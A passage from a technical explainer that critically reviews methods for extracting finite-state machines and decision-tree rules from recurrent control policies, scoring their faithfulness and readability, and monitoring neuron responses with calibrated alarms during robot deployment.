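In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) extract such machines from trained networks. A recurrent network's memory is a vector of real numbers, so it rarely has exactly the same value twice. They train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, to squeeze each memory vector through a few units that can only be −1, 0 or 1. A second autoencoder does the same for the observation's features. If *E* is the encoder and *D* the decoder,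 each one computes

$$b(x) = D(\text{quantize}(E(x)))$$

They insert both autoencoders into the policy, which then runs on the discrete codes. If it performs worse, they fine-tune it to reproduce the original network's action probabilities. Then they run it and record the old memory code, observation code, new memory code and action for each transition. Every distinct memory code becomes a state of the machine.

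The last step merges states that behave the same way. Suppose a robot's table looks like this:

| Memory state | Action | Next state if there is a wall ahead | Next state if the way is clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | forward | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | forward | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | turn | 3 | 1 |

States 1 and 2 have the same action. A wall leads from either one to state 3, and a clear path leads from each to the other. No series of observations can reveal which of the two the machine is in, so they can be merged. In the resulting two-state machine, a wall leads to "turn" and a clear path leads to "forward" whatever the robot was doing before, so the policy doesn't need its memory.

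Koul and colleagues tested the procedure on small artificial tasks for which the correct machines were known, and it recovered the correct machine in 11 of 12 configurations. They then applied it to six Atari games. One Pong machine shrank from 373 memory states to 3 without losing any points and, like the robot above, needed no memory. The Bowling machines had only one observation code, so the policy played a fixed sequence of actions regardless of what was on the screen.

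The finite-state machines did less well on Breakout, scoring between 377 and 423 compared with the original network's 773. After clearing the first board, the player has to press the fire button to continue, and the discrete policy didn't do this. Koul and colleagues traced the drop in score to poor reconstruction of rare moments. The minimum leaf size in Wang and colleagues' trees carries a similar risk of handling them poorly.

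### Why the smallest machine can mislead

Koul and colleagues left interpreting the states to future work. In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2020), Danesh, Koul and colleagues tried to interpret the minimized machines and found frames in the same state that a person would see as unrelated. Merging states only has to preserve the actions, so it can combine moments that have nothing else in common.

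The recorded tables probably make this worse. A Pong machine with 384 states and 369 observation codes has more than 140,000 possible table entries, but a policy playing a deterministic game fills in very few of them. Merging states is then easy because little recorded behaviour contradicts it, but merging can also change what the policy does in new situations. In Lunar Lander, which is partly random, one machine scored 204.9 before minimization and 147 afterwards, although the two versions are supposed to be equivalent.

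Danesh and colleagues therefore keep the full machine and simplify only the drawing. For example, they replace an unbranched chain of states with a single arrow. This leaves the decision points, where the next state depends on the observation. One Bowling machine had 630 states but only 5 decision points.

They then check whether each decision matters. They remove one decision point at a time by forcing the machine to take the most common branch, and measure the score again. In all seven Atari games they studied, they could remove every decision point with no loss in score. In Pong, the policy had been choosing between loops according to a tiny difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds. A map of the pixels that influenced this choice highlighted the ball and the tips of the paddles, so the choice would look like sensible play.

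This also changes how we should interpret the earlier Pong machine. Koul and colleagues concluded that their policy could act on the current frame without memory, while Danesh and colleagues could make theirs ignore the frames. Both can be true in a deterministic game, where the frame and the time step each determine the other. We can therefore learn little from a machine extracted from such a game about how a policy would use observations in a less predictable world.

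In the control tasks, which have random elements, the decisions did matter. For CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, the pruned machine kept two decision points and a perfect score. It switches from pushing left to pushing right mainly when the pole's velocity passes a threshold. In Lunar Lander, pruning left 230 of 249 decision points, too many to describe briefly. Danesh and colleagues also found that in Atari games with added randomness, different episodes produced mostly different states.

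Two features limit the use of these machines for robots. First, each state has one action attached to it. This suits games and these control tasks, which have few discrete actions, but HalfCheetah's six continuous torques would also have to be discretized. Second, the states are just codes. A machine runs on observations alone, so the camera car could use one without measuring *d* or μ, but an engineer couldn't tell from "state 197" where the car is. To find out, someone would have to record the true states that occur with each code and look for a rule that separates them, which again means fitting trees.

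### Checking a machine against a requirement

If we have a finite-state machine for the policy and a finite model of the environment, we can pair each environment state with each memory state to form a Markov chain. Standard software can then compute the probability that the chain satisfies a temporal formula. This analysis is very hard to do on the original network.

The corridor has four cells and the machine has three memory states, so there are at most twelve combinations. Suppose each move fails with probability 0.1 and leaves the agent where it is. The agent is required to reach the goal within three steps with probability at least 0.9. It reaches the goal in time only if all three moves succeed, which has probability 0.9³ = 0.729, so the machine does not meet the requirement. If moves never failed, the same machine would reach the goal in time with probability 1.

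*Counterexample-Guided Strategy Improvement for POMDPs Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2019) applied this approach to partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), in which the agent receives observations instead of the state. They trained a recurrent network, restricted it to a finite memory and verified the resulting Markov chain against a temporal formula. In their experiments, this improved on existing POMDP methods by up to three orders of magnitude in solving time and model size. *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2020) continued this work, and *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes the approach as a loop. Engineers extract a machine from the network and verify it. If it fails, they refine the machine or generate more training data for the network, then repeat the process.

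The guarantee holds for the machine in the modelled environment. If the robot runs the original network instead, any difference between the network and the machine can invalidate the guarantee. The model must also specify the probability of each observation in each state, so camera images pose the same problem as they do for belief updates.

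## Testing whether the extracted rules are faithful and readable

Testing extracted rules involves three questions: whether a rule matches its neuron, whether the neuron matters to the robot's actions, and whether the rule helps a person. These questions are separate because a rule can accurately describe a neuron that has no effect on the robot, and even an accurate rule for an important neuron may not help an engineer. Wang and colleagues have some evidence on each question.

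### How well the rules match the neurons

Neuron-response variance, the measure used above to compare tree settings, is the average variance within a decision path, so lower is better:

$$\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{K^i}\sum_{k=1}^{K^i}\operatorname{Var}_{\text{steps on path }k}\left[\frac{z_t^i}{Z^i}\right] \tag{3}$$

Here *K*ⁱ is the number of paths in neuron *i*'s tree, and *Z*ⁱ depends on the range of the neuron's response, so that neurons with large outputs don't dominate. Every path counts equally, whether it covers 10% of the time steps or 70%.

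The score doesn't account for how much a neuron's response varied before the tree divided it. Suppose a neuron stays near one value apart from brief spikes, and its standard deviation is a tenth of its range. That neuron would score 0.01 without a tree, which is better than any network's average on Pendulum or HalfCheetah.

The mutual information gap measures whether each rule belongs to a single neuron, and higher is better. Researchers developed it for models whose true factors they knew, such as the type of object in an image. Robot behaviour has no known factors of this kind, so Wang and colleagues pool the decision paths of all the neurons and treat each path *P*ₖ as a factor. For each path, they measure how much information each neuron carries about it, then subtract the second-highest amount from the highest.

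They also correct for overlap between the rules. In the driving NCP, neuron 1 has the rule "μ > 0.05" and neuron 5 has "*d* > −0.15 ∧ μ > 0.06", so a neuron that follows one of these rules will also carry information about the other. With the correction, the gap is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{H[P_k]}\Big(I[z^{i^*};P_k]-\max_{j\neq i^*}\big(I[z^j;P_k]-I[z^j;P_k;P_{k^j}]\big)\Big) \tag{4}$$

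where *i*\* is the best-informed neuron and *P* with the subscript *k*ʲ is the rule that neuron *j* matches best. The three-way term is the part of neuron *j*'s information about *P*ₖ that comes from the overlap with its own best rule. (The published formula lacks the inner brackets, but the derivation in the appendix requires them.)

For example, suppose a rule has an entropy of 1 bit, the best neuron carries 0.6 bits about it, and the runner-up carries 0.5. The uncorrected gap is 0.1. If 0.3 of the runner-up's bits come from overlap, only the remaining 0.2 is subtracted from the best neuron's 0.6, and the gap becomes 0.4.

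Wang and colleagues don't compute the three-way term directly. They use a lower bound that needs only the overlap between the two rules:

$$I[z^j;P_k]-I[z^j;P_k;P_{k^j}] \;\ge\; \max\big(0,\; I[z^j;P_k]-I[P_k;P_{k^j}]\big)$$

Since equation 4 subtracts this quantity, replacing it with a lower bound can only make the gap larger.

The correction also fails to penalize real duplication. In the HalfCheetah NCP, neuron 0 splits on the back foot's angle at −0.05, and neuron 1 splits on the same angle at −0.04. A disentangled network should avoid such pairs. But because the two rules are almost identical, nearly all of the runner-up's information counts as overlap, and the neurons score as if each represented a different factor.

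Modularity, where higher is better, starts from the neuron instead. It compares the neuron's best-matching rule, *k*\*, with all the others:

$$\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_i\left(1-\frac{\sum_{k\ne k^*}\big(I[z^i;P_k]-I[z^i;P_k;P_{k^*}]\big)^2}{(K-1)\,I[z^i;P_{k^*}]^2}\right) \tag{5}$$

A neuron that carries information about only one rule scores 1. But dividing by *K* − 1 makes high scores easy to reach. With 33 rules, for example, a neuron scores 0.97 even if it carries 0.5 bits about its best match and, after the correction, 0.25 bits about each of four others.

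### Which networks score best

| | Pendulum: variance | Pendulum: gap | HalfCheetah: variance | HalfCheetah: gap | Driving: variance | Driving: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FC | 0.0242 | 0.301 | 0.0187 | 0.182 | 0.0124 | 0.135 |
| GRU | 0.0329 | 0.276 | 0.0259 | 0.183 | 0.0158 | 0.161 |
| LSTM | 0.0216 | 0.230 | 0.0108 | 0.145 | 0.0172 | 0.195 |
| ODE-RNN | 0.0287 | 0.306 | 0.0210 | 0.188 | 0.0151 | 0.159 |
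| CfC | 0.0272 | 0.289 | 0.0234 | 0.160 | 0.0191 | 0.139 |
| NCP | 0.0240 | 0.365 | 0.0107 | 0.216 | 0.0068 | 0.390 |

The NCP has the largest gap on every task. The LSTM has a lower variance than the NCP on Pendulum, and their variances are nearly equal on HalfCheetah. The NCP ranks first on modularity for Pendulum and HalfCheetah, but third on driving, behind the LSTM and the GRU.

For Pendulum and HalfCheetah, Wang and colleagues trained five copies of each network from different random seeds. The NCP has the largest gap, ahead of the second-place ODE-RNN by 0.059 on Pendulum and 0.028 on HalfCheetah. The spread among the NCP's copies is 0.052 on Pendulum and 0.042 on HalfCheetah, so five copies are too few to be confident about leads of this size. On driving, the NCP's gap is twice that of the next network, but Wang and colleagues report only one value per network, with no spread, so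 this could be the result of one lucky training run.

The ranking also depends on the tree settings. When Wang and colleagues refitted the Pendulum trees with a leaf minimum of 20%, the fully connected network overtook the NCP, with a gap of 0.380 to the NCP's 0.343. When they raised the pruning parameter α from 0.001 to 0.01, the NCP fell from first to fourth in variance. Still, the NCP had the largest gap in four of the five settings they tried, and the LSTM had the lowest variance in four. Modularity is less dependable, because the GRU's score with the usual settings is 0.910 in the main results but 0.955 in the table of refits, where it ties with the NCP.

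### Rules as their own standard

A more basic problem is that the factors in these scores come from the trees, and each tree is fitted to one of the neurons being tested. A neuron that its tree fits reasonably well must therefore carry information about its own rules. The gap mostly measures whether the other neurons carry less of that information, which could also happen if each neuron arbitrarily followed a different state variable.

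Behaviour that no tree captures can't lower the gap, because it is missing from the list of factors. The variance score uses the same rollouts as the fit, so it doesn't show how well the rules hold on new ones. The ODE-RNN failed to learn to drive, but it has a larger gap than the fully connected network and the CfC, which both succeeded.

The test would be fairer if the factors came from another source. For example, a researcher could use foot contacts in the simulator to label the phases of the cheetah's stride, then measure whether each neuron follows one phase. Scores from an untrained network with random weights would also be a useful baseline, but Wang and colleagues don't report them.

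### Whether the neurons affect the driving

Wang and colleagues removed the eight command neurons of the driving NCP one at a time to find out which ones matter. They measured performance as the share of the path length covered without a crash, which was 1.00 for the intact network.

| Removed neuron | State variables in its rules | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | heading δ, heading error μ | 0.24 |
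| 1 | μ | 0.07 |
| 2 | δ, μ | 0.09 |
| 3 | speed *v*, lateral deviation *d* | 1.00 |
| 4 | *v* | 0.969 |
| 5 | *d*, μ, *v* | 0.29 |
| 6 | δ, μ, *d*, *v* | 0.03 |
| 7 | none (no tree) | 1.00 |

Wang and colleagues suspected from the rules that neurons 3, 4 and 7 would matter little, because neurons 3 and 4 mostly follow speed and neuron 7 has no tree. The car can do without these three neurons but needs the other five. A random choice of three of the eight neurons would have a 1 in 56 chance of picking this set. If they chose the three before seeing the results, as their account implies, the rules contain useful information about which neurons the car needs. Only the five essential neurons have rules about μ, and they include neuron 5, whose five-path driving tree was the earlier example.

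But removing a neuron shows whether the car needs it, not whether the extracted rule describes it correctly. Neuron 1 has only two rules, μ ≤ 0.05 and μ > 0.05. The car crashes early without this neuron, but it would do so whether the correct threshold was 0.05 or 0.02, because removal deletes the whole response. The neuron could also be responding to something in the image that varies with μ. A sensible rule can also belong to a neuron the car doesn't need. At speeds above 7.72, neuron 3's tree separates three ranges of *d*, which a lane-keeping car has to control, yet the car drives just as well without the neuron.

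A neuron can also seem unimportant for reasons unrelated to its rules. Each of the two motor neurons apparently receives input from only four of the eight command neurons, so some command neurons may have little influence because of the wiring. Other neurons may also take over a neuron's role. The score counts only crashes, so driving at the wrong speed while staying in the lane would not lower it. This is a particular concern for neurons 3 and 4, since the policy controls speed as well as steering.

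Wang and colleagues don't specify what replaces a removed neuron's output, so unusual inputs may cause some of the damage, as with the random numbers in the look-ahead experiment.

A more direct test of the rules would replace each response with its tree's prediction, as in the Othello study. In the simulator, the trees could run at every time step. If the car still kept to its lane, the handful of values in each tree would be enough to drive with. If it crashed, the trees would be missing something the policy needs.

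### Counting what a person has to read

For readability, Wang and colleagues rely on earlier experiments about what slows people down when they use rules. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) wrote rules for recommending food and medicine to imaginary aliens, so that nobody could use prior knowledge. They varied the size of the explanation (the number of lines and the number of terms in a line) and the number of cognitive chunks, which are combinations of conditions that may recur throughout the rules. A chunk could be spelled out each time or replaced by a name.

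The researchers recruited 900 people online and analysed the answers of the 367 who met their criteria, mainly by passing a set of practice questions. Each extra chunk, or group of conditions, added about 6 seconds to the time people took to answer correctly, and each extra line about 1 second. Surprisingly, people took 8 to 13 seconds longer when the chunks had names than when the conditions were spelled out, so calling a group of conditions "recover" may make a robot's rules slower to understand.

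None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they told participants to put accuracy before speed, so any difficulty appeared in response times. The experiments therefore show that simpler rules are quicker to use, but not that people understand them better.

Wang and colleagues adapt these ideas by counting the rules per neuron, the conditions per rule and the new symbols per neuron. The published driving figures for the NCP and the GRU match a count of the state variables in each tree. For example, neuron 5 of the driving NCP has five rules, an average of 2.2 conditions per rule and three symbols (*d*, μ and *v*).

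The adapted counts differ slightly from the quantities of the same names that Lage and colleagues tested. Their study varied horizontal size by changing the length of the recommendation at the end of each rule, because people could scan the conditions at the start quickly. Their chunks were also new concepts built from several inputs, while a state variable is just an input. Like TLNet's conciseness score, the adapted counts measure how much there is to read, not whether anyone understands it.

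By these counts, the NCP has the simplest rules on Pendulum, with 3.45 per neuron compared with 4.70 to 5.00 for the other networks, and on HalfCheetah, with 3.94 compared with 5.62 to 6.00. On driving, the GRU has slightly fewer rules per neuron than the NCP, 3.88 compared with 4.12. These averages are possible only if a neuron without a tree counts as having one rule with no conditions, so an idle neuron makes its network look easier to read.

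### Do disentangled networks have simpler rules?

Wang and colleagues argue that disentanglement indicates readability, because networks with better disentanglement scores tend to have simpler rules. They measure this with Spearman's rank correlation, reversing signs where necessary so that 1 always means perfect agreement. The mutual information gap has the highest correlations. On driving, its correlation is 0.657 with the number of rules and 0.771 with both the conditions per rule and the number of symbols.

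The calculation for conditions per rule shows how little data is involved. From largest gap to smallest, the order is NCP, LSTM, GRU, ODE-RNN, CfC, FC. From shortest rules to longest, it is GRU, NCP, LSTM, ODE-RNN, FC, CfC. The networks' ranks in the two lists differ by 1, 1, 2, 0, 1 and 1, so

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\,(1+1+4+0+1+1)}{6\,(6^2-1)} = 1-\frac{48}{210} \approx 0.771$$

Of the 720 possible orders, 37 agree at least this well, so a random order would do so 5.1% of the time. The University of York's *Upper Critical Values of Spearman's Rank Correlation Coefficient Rs* lists the threshold for significance at the 5% level with six items as 0.829 in a one-sided test and 0.886 in a two-sided test. The highest of the nine correlations that Wang and colleagues computed for the driving task is 0.771, so none reaches either threshold.

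On Pendulum and HalfCheetah, the gap's correlations are lower, between 0.42 and 0.51, but they seem to come from all thirty trained networks. They are better evidence because they exceed the two-sided critical value for a sample of thirty, which is 0.362. However, five copies of the same kind of network aren't fully independent.

Wang and colleagues also conclude that the agreement improves as tasks become more complex, but they compare correlations among thirty networks with correlations among six. Across the six published averages for each task, the rank correlation between gap and rule length is 0.77 on Pendulum, about 0.35 on HalfCheetah and 0.77 on driving, so it shows no such trend.

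The gap and the simplicity of the rules also both depend on the same trees. For the fully connected network on Pendulum, raising the minimum leaf size from 1% to 20% of the data limited each tree to five leaves and increased the gap from 0.282 to 0.380, although the networks had not changed. Some of the agreement between a large gap and simple rules may therefore come from the trees rather than the networks.

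### Ten people guess the steering

Wang and colleagues also tested their rules on ten people. Each question showed a camera image and the rules inferred from the neurons' responses, and asked which of two steering angles the policy would choose. One was the policy's actual command and the other was a random angle with the opposite sign. Participants could decline to choose, and they could tick a box if the rules didn't help.

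| | NCP | Other networks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.648 | 0.603 |
| Share of answers without the "not helping" box ticked | 0.971 | 0.814 |

Both accuracies are above 0.5, so Wang and colleagues conclude that the rules are useful. But no one answered the questions without the rules. If the road in the image bends left, a person can guess that the car will steer left, so people might reach an accuracy of 0.65 from the images alone. The rules might even have made people's guesses worse, since inferred rules are often false (the NCP's decision path accuracy on driving is 0.596).

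The option to abstain also makes 0.5 a doubtful baseline. Wang and colleagues don't explain whether they counted abstentions as wrong or left them out. If they counted them as wrong and people abstained on a fifth of the questions, an accuracy of 0.648 would mean that 81% of people's guesses were right. If they left them out, the accuracy covers only the questions that people felt able to answer.

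The difference of 0.045 between the NCP and the other networks is smaller than either group's standard deviation (0.065 and 0.053). It may also reflect the driving more than the rules, because a policy that steers sensibly is easier to predict from a picture. Wang and colleagues also see a positive correlation between satisfaction and accuracy, but they compare only two groups, so the averages had to either rise together or move in opposite directions.

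The study's questionnaire had 144 questions, but the description accounts for only 124 of them, 62 about the NCP and 62 about the other networks. Response times were part of the design but are missing from the results. The questionnaire took about 20 minutes, or 8 seconds per question, so participants had little time to study an image and a set of rules.

Wang and colleagues call this a minimal experiment and recommend a more rigorous one. A better version could show people the same images with the correct rules, with no rules, and with rules from a different moment. If the rules help, people should be most accurate with the correct ones.

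### Measuring readability without people

User studies are expensive, so Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, propose using computational effort as a proxy for a reader's effort. They train simpler policies to imitate a trained deep network. These are linear policies, decision trees, smaller neural networks and oblique trees, whose tests can use weighted sums of variables.

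The training method that worked best on the simpler control tasks and simulated robots has the student policy act in the environment while the original network supplies the correct action for each state the student reaches. The student therefore learns what to do after its own mistakes, which it wouldn't learn from only the states the original network visits. Kohler and colleagues produced about 40,000 policies over many runs.

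They then "unfold" each policy into plain Python, with every operation written out in sequence. For example, a linear policy for MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to climb a hill, becomes three weighted sums of position and velocity, followed by comparisons that find the largest. They use the time the program takes to choose an action as a proxy for the effort of working out one decision by hand, and its size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy. A large tree can score badly on size but well on time, because each decision follows only one path.

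Before unfolding, policies of the same kind had similar scores even when they had very different numbers of parameters, contradicting user studies in which people found larger models harder to read. After unfolding, Kohler and colleagues reached similar conclusions to those studies. They also found that a more readable policy sometimes earns more reward than a less readable one. No kind of policy offered the best compromise on every task. Small neural networks tended to earn the most on the simpler control tasks, while trees tended to do best on Atari games, where the policies received a list of objects instead of pixels.

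The method needs few resources and lets researchers compare different kinds of policy, but it measures a computer's effort, which differs from a person's. A processor can multiply two numbers about as easily as it compares them, whereas most people would much rather check whether *d* is above 0.04 than multiply a velocity by −30.830, as the MountainCar policy requires. The method's agreement with the broad conclusions of user studies also doesn't show that it can detect small differences between policies.

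The driving NCP's trees would probably do well on both measures. There are seven trees of depth 3, so finding every neuron's rule for a known state takes at most 21 comparisons. But these rules only predict the neurons' responses, so a person would still have to calculate the rest of the network by hand to work out the steering command.

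## Checking a policy during deployment

Extracted rules can also help engineers check a policy while the robot runs. At each time step, a monitor reads the neuron responses, infers a rule from them and compares that rule with a reference. If the two don't match, the monitor can log the mismatch, warn a person or hand control to a fallback, such as a simple controller that stops the car.

The fallback has to take over early enough to help. A car travelling at 7.5 m/s with a heading error of 0.1 rad drifts sideways at about 0.75 m/s. It moves from 0.3 m to 0.5 m off the lane centre in 0.27 s, or less than three camera frames, so a monitor that waits for five alarms in a row would react too late.

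Engineers can choose among four references:

| Reference | What engineers need beforehand | What an alarm means |
|---|---|---|
| A known failure rule | Recorded failures | The robot may be in a situation that led to failure before |
| An independent state estimate | A second way to measure the state | The inferred rule or the estimate is wrong |
| A requirement | A requirement about the same variables | The inferred rule contradicts the requirement |
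| The responses seen in training | Recorded responses | The network is responding in a new way |

### Two failure branches in HalfCheetah

Wang and colleagues suggest that their method can help detect failures, using command neuron 3 of the HalfCheetah NCP as an example. Its tree first splits on the angular velocity of the front thigh at −6.91. Below that threshold it splits on the height of the body's front tip (at −0.08), and above it on the angle of the front foot (at −0.13). They interpret two branches as ways the robot trips when a foot lands too early, either stumbling forward or flipping.

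HalfCheetah episodes don't end when the robot falls, so there was no ready-made record of failures. Wang and colleagues used the run reward instead, which measures how far the robot moves forward in each step. They picked out the time steps for each branch by the neuron's response alone. For example, a response of −0.914 or less counted as a forward flip. They then averaged the reward over the following steps:

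| | 1 step later | 2 steps later | 3 steps later | 4 steps later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early touchdown active | 5.41 | 5.41 | 6.05 | 6.73 |
| Early touchdown inactive | 6.24 | 6.23 | 6.03 | 5.81 |
| Forward flip active | 7.15 | 6.43 | 5.39 | 5.00 |
| Forward flip inactive | 5.36 | 5.79 | 6.43 | 6.66 |

Their explanation is that an early touchdown brakes the robot immediately, while a flip first throws the body forward and then leaves it in a bad position to continue. The numbers fit this explanation, but they also fit the normal speeding up and slowing down within a stride.

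The table makes it possible to estimate how often each branch is active. Every column averages the reward over nearly the same recorded steps, so the overall average should hardly change from column to column. If early touchdown is active in a share *p* of the steps, then

$$5.405\,p + 6.235\,(1-p) = 6.730\,p + 5.813\,(1-p)$$

which gives *p* ≈ 0.24. The same calculation for the forward flip gives 0.38. Both imply an overall average of 6.03, and the two middle columns agree with it, so the estimates are probably sound.

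The two branches together would then cover about 62% of the time steps. A robot that runs well can't be tripping for most of the run, so these branches probably follow normal phases of the stride, perhaps with some real stumbles among them. Over all four steps, the average reward is also only 3% lower when early touchdown is active than when it is inactive, and 1% lower for the forward flip. The active and inactive cases differ mostly in when the robot earns the reward.

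The minimum leaf size makes this outcome likely, because it prevents a tree from giving rare failures a leaf of their own.

The table therefore shows an association between a neuron's response and later reward. Testing a failure detector would require a definition of failure, such as the robot's body turning upside down, and labels for when it happened. Researchers could then measure the detection rate (the share of failures that trigger an alarm), the false-alarm rate (the share of normal steps that trigger one) and how early the alarms come, none of which Wang and colleagues report.

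### Why most alarms can be false

Even a fairly accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose failures occupy 1% of time steps, and a detector catches 90% of them with a false-alarm rate of 5%. The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.90}{0.01 \times 0.90 + 0.99 \times 0.05} \approx 0.15$$

In 10,000 steps there would be 90 real alarms and 495 false ones. At ten steps per second, an alarm would sound every 1.7 seconds on average, and a driver would soon ignore the alarms. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.9%.

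The forward-flip branch would be a much worse alarm. Even if it caught every failure, fewer than 3% of its alarms would be real, because it would be active in 38% of steps and failures occur in only 1%.

Requiring two alarms in a row can reduce false alarms. If errors at successive steps were independent and each failure lasted long enough, the detection rate would fall to 81% and the false-alarm rate to 0.25%, so about 77% of the double alarms would be real. But successive camera images are nearly identical, so whatever causes a false alarm in one frame will often cause another in the next. The improvement would therefore be smaller, and engineers would have to measure it on whole recorded runs.

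### Comparing rules with an estimate or a requirement

An independent state estimate can show that a rule is false. For example, engineers can fit a test car with a precise positioning unit and check whether "*d* > 0.04 ∧ μ ≤ 0.06" is true while the policy drives from camera images. The estimate should not depend on the same camera, because glare could distort the policy's input and the estimate in the same way.

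Inferred rules are often false even when the car drives well. For the driving NCP, about four in ten conditions in the inferred rules do not match the true state, so an alarm for every mismatch would sound almost constantly. Engineers could instead record the usual mismatch rate and look for an increase over several seconds, though this would delay the alarm.

Comparing a rule with a requirement has a different problem, which is that the same rule can be true in both safe and unsafe positions. If the car must stay within 0.5 m of the lane centre, only one of the five rules for neuron 5 in the driving NCP guarantees this, "−0.15 < *d* ≤ 0.04 ∧ μ ≤ 0.06". The other four allow both safe and unsafe positions. For instance, "*d* > 0.04 ∧ μ ≤ 0.06" can be true at 0.1 m and at 2 m.

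No rule in any of this network's trees implies that the car has broken the requirement, because their thresholds for *d* all lie within 0.15 m of the centre. The monitor could therefore never raise a definite alarm, even with perfect inference. CART places thresholds where they best explain the neuron's response, so they may not match the limits that people care about. Engineers could add a split at the 0.5 m limit by hand, but if the car rarely goes that far out, they would have little data on how the neuron responds there.

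One neuron in the driving GRU has a tree that splits at *d* = 0.61. Three of the tree's six leaves lie beyond that threshold, and each leaf must hold at least 10% of the recorded steps. The GRU therefore drove more than 0.61 m off centre in at least 30% of those steps, although it covered 92% of the path length without a crash. Engineers could learn this from the tree before deployment, without inferring any rules at run time, so in this case the tree is more useful for reviewing the policy than for monitoring it.

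### Responses outside the training range

A monitor can also check whether the network's responses resemble those from training, which requires neither rules nor states. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, do this for image classifiers. They choose a layer near the output and count each neuron as on if its value is above zero and off if it is zero. For each class, they store the on/off patterns of all the training images that the network classifies correctly. At run time, the monitor raises an alarm if a new image's pattern isn't in the set for the class the network chose.

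With 40 neurons there are about a trillion possible patterns, so many harmless images will produce one that was never recorded. Cheng and colleagues therefore also accept patterns that differ from a recorded one in up to γ neurons. For γ = 2, each recorded pattern has 40 + 780 = 820 such neighbours. They store the sets in binary decision diagrams, a compact data structure that keeps lookups fast but becomes impractical beyond about 200 neurons. For larger layers, they monitor only the neurons with the most influence on the chosen class.

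They tested a network that misclassified 1.19% of images of handwritten digits. Cheng and colleagues report the first two columns of results below, and the third follows from them:

| γ | Images with an alarm | Alarms on misclassified images | Misclassified images with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% | 16% |

Accepting more patterns makes each alarm more informative, but the monitor then misses most of the errors. Cheng and colleagues highlight that the monitor with γ = 2 raises no alarm for 99.4% of images. It also raises no alarm for 84% of the misclassified images.

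The trade-off was better for a stop-sign monitor on a traffic-sign network. Raising γ from 0 to 3 reduced alarms from 32.92% to 4.58% of images, yet the monitor still flagged about three quarters of the misclassified images it had flagged at γ = 0. In both experiments, the reported results come from the same images used to compare values of γ, so the chosen setting might do worse on new images.

Cheng and colleagues argue that such alarms are always genuine, which makes the monitor easier to certify. They are genuine in that the pattern is new, but the network can still be right, as it was for 68% of the digit images that triggered an alarm at γ = 2.

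On/off patterns discard how strongly a neuron responds. *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) keeps this information by recording each neuron's lowest and highest response for a class, and these ranges together form a box. In a small example from the paper, the responses of two neurons for one class lie between 0 and 0.04 and between 0.27 and 0.39. A new input with responses of 0.03 and 0.35 is inside the box, while one with 0.20 and 0.35 is outside and triggers an alarm.

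A single box can include a lot of empty space. If the recorded responses cluster around (0, 0) and (1, 1), the smallest box around them also contains (0, 1), which never occurred. Henzinger and colleagues so group the responses into clusters and give each cluster its own box. They show that an alarm proves an input doesn't belong to the predicted class only if the boxes have converged, meaning that no further example of a known class would enlarge them. Nobody can confirm this from a finite set of driving images. A response inside a box doesn't prove that the input belongs to the predicted class either, because a new kind of input can produce familiar responses.

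Boxes suit small robot policies better than on/off patterns because many neurons in these policies vary continuously and have no natural "off" value. A single box for eight command neurons needs only 16 bounds, two per neuron. Some methods fall between boxes and on/off patterns. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) uses two bits per neuron to distinguish four ranges of values, and *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes a method that sets the on/off threshold at a percentile of the neuron's values.

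But a steering policy has no classes, so engineers would have to use the same boxes for all actions or divide the actions into groups. They also need to decide which runs count as good. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) records responses from both correct and incorrect decisions. A new response can then match known successes, known failures, both or neither, so the same monitor can check for known failures and new behaviour.

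### Calibrating alarms

Conformal calibration is a way to choose an alarm threshold with a limit on false alarms. Engineers collect *n* successful runs and give each one a score, such as the furthest that any neuron strayed from its usual range. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and set the threshold at position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where α is the false-alarm rate they will accept. With 99 runs and α = 0.05, the threshold is the 95th score. A new successful run then has at most a 5% chance of exceeding it.

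This holds for any score and any network, as long as the new run and the calibration runs are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the runs is equally probable. The new run is then no more likely than any other to have the highest score. Runs on the same roads in the same mix of weather may be exchangeable. If all the calibration runs were in summer and the new one is in snow, the 5% limit no longer applies. Successive frames of one run aren't exchangeable with frames from other runs, so the calculation above uses one score per run.

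The limit applies to the false-alarm rate averaged over possible sets of calibration runs. With 99 runs and no tied scores, the rate for a particular threshold has a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points around 5%. Even a 5% rate may be too high. If each run lasts ten seconds, an hour of driving contains 360 runs and would produce about 18 false alarms. Reducing this to one per hour requires α = 1/360 and therefore at least 359 successful calibration runs.

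The same reasoning applies to box monitors. For each of eight neurons, a new run has a 1 in 101 chance of exceeding the highest response in 100 exchangeable runs, and the same chance of falling below the lowest. These chances add up to 16/101, so up to 16% of normal runs could leave the box at some point, even though the box was built from as many as 10,000 time steps.

Conformal calibration on successful runs limits false alarms but not missed failures. A score unrelated to failure would also meet the 5% limit on false alarms but miss about 95% of failures. Engineers need recorded failures to test whether the score detects them.

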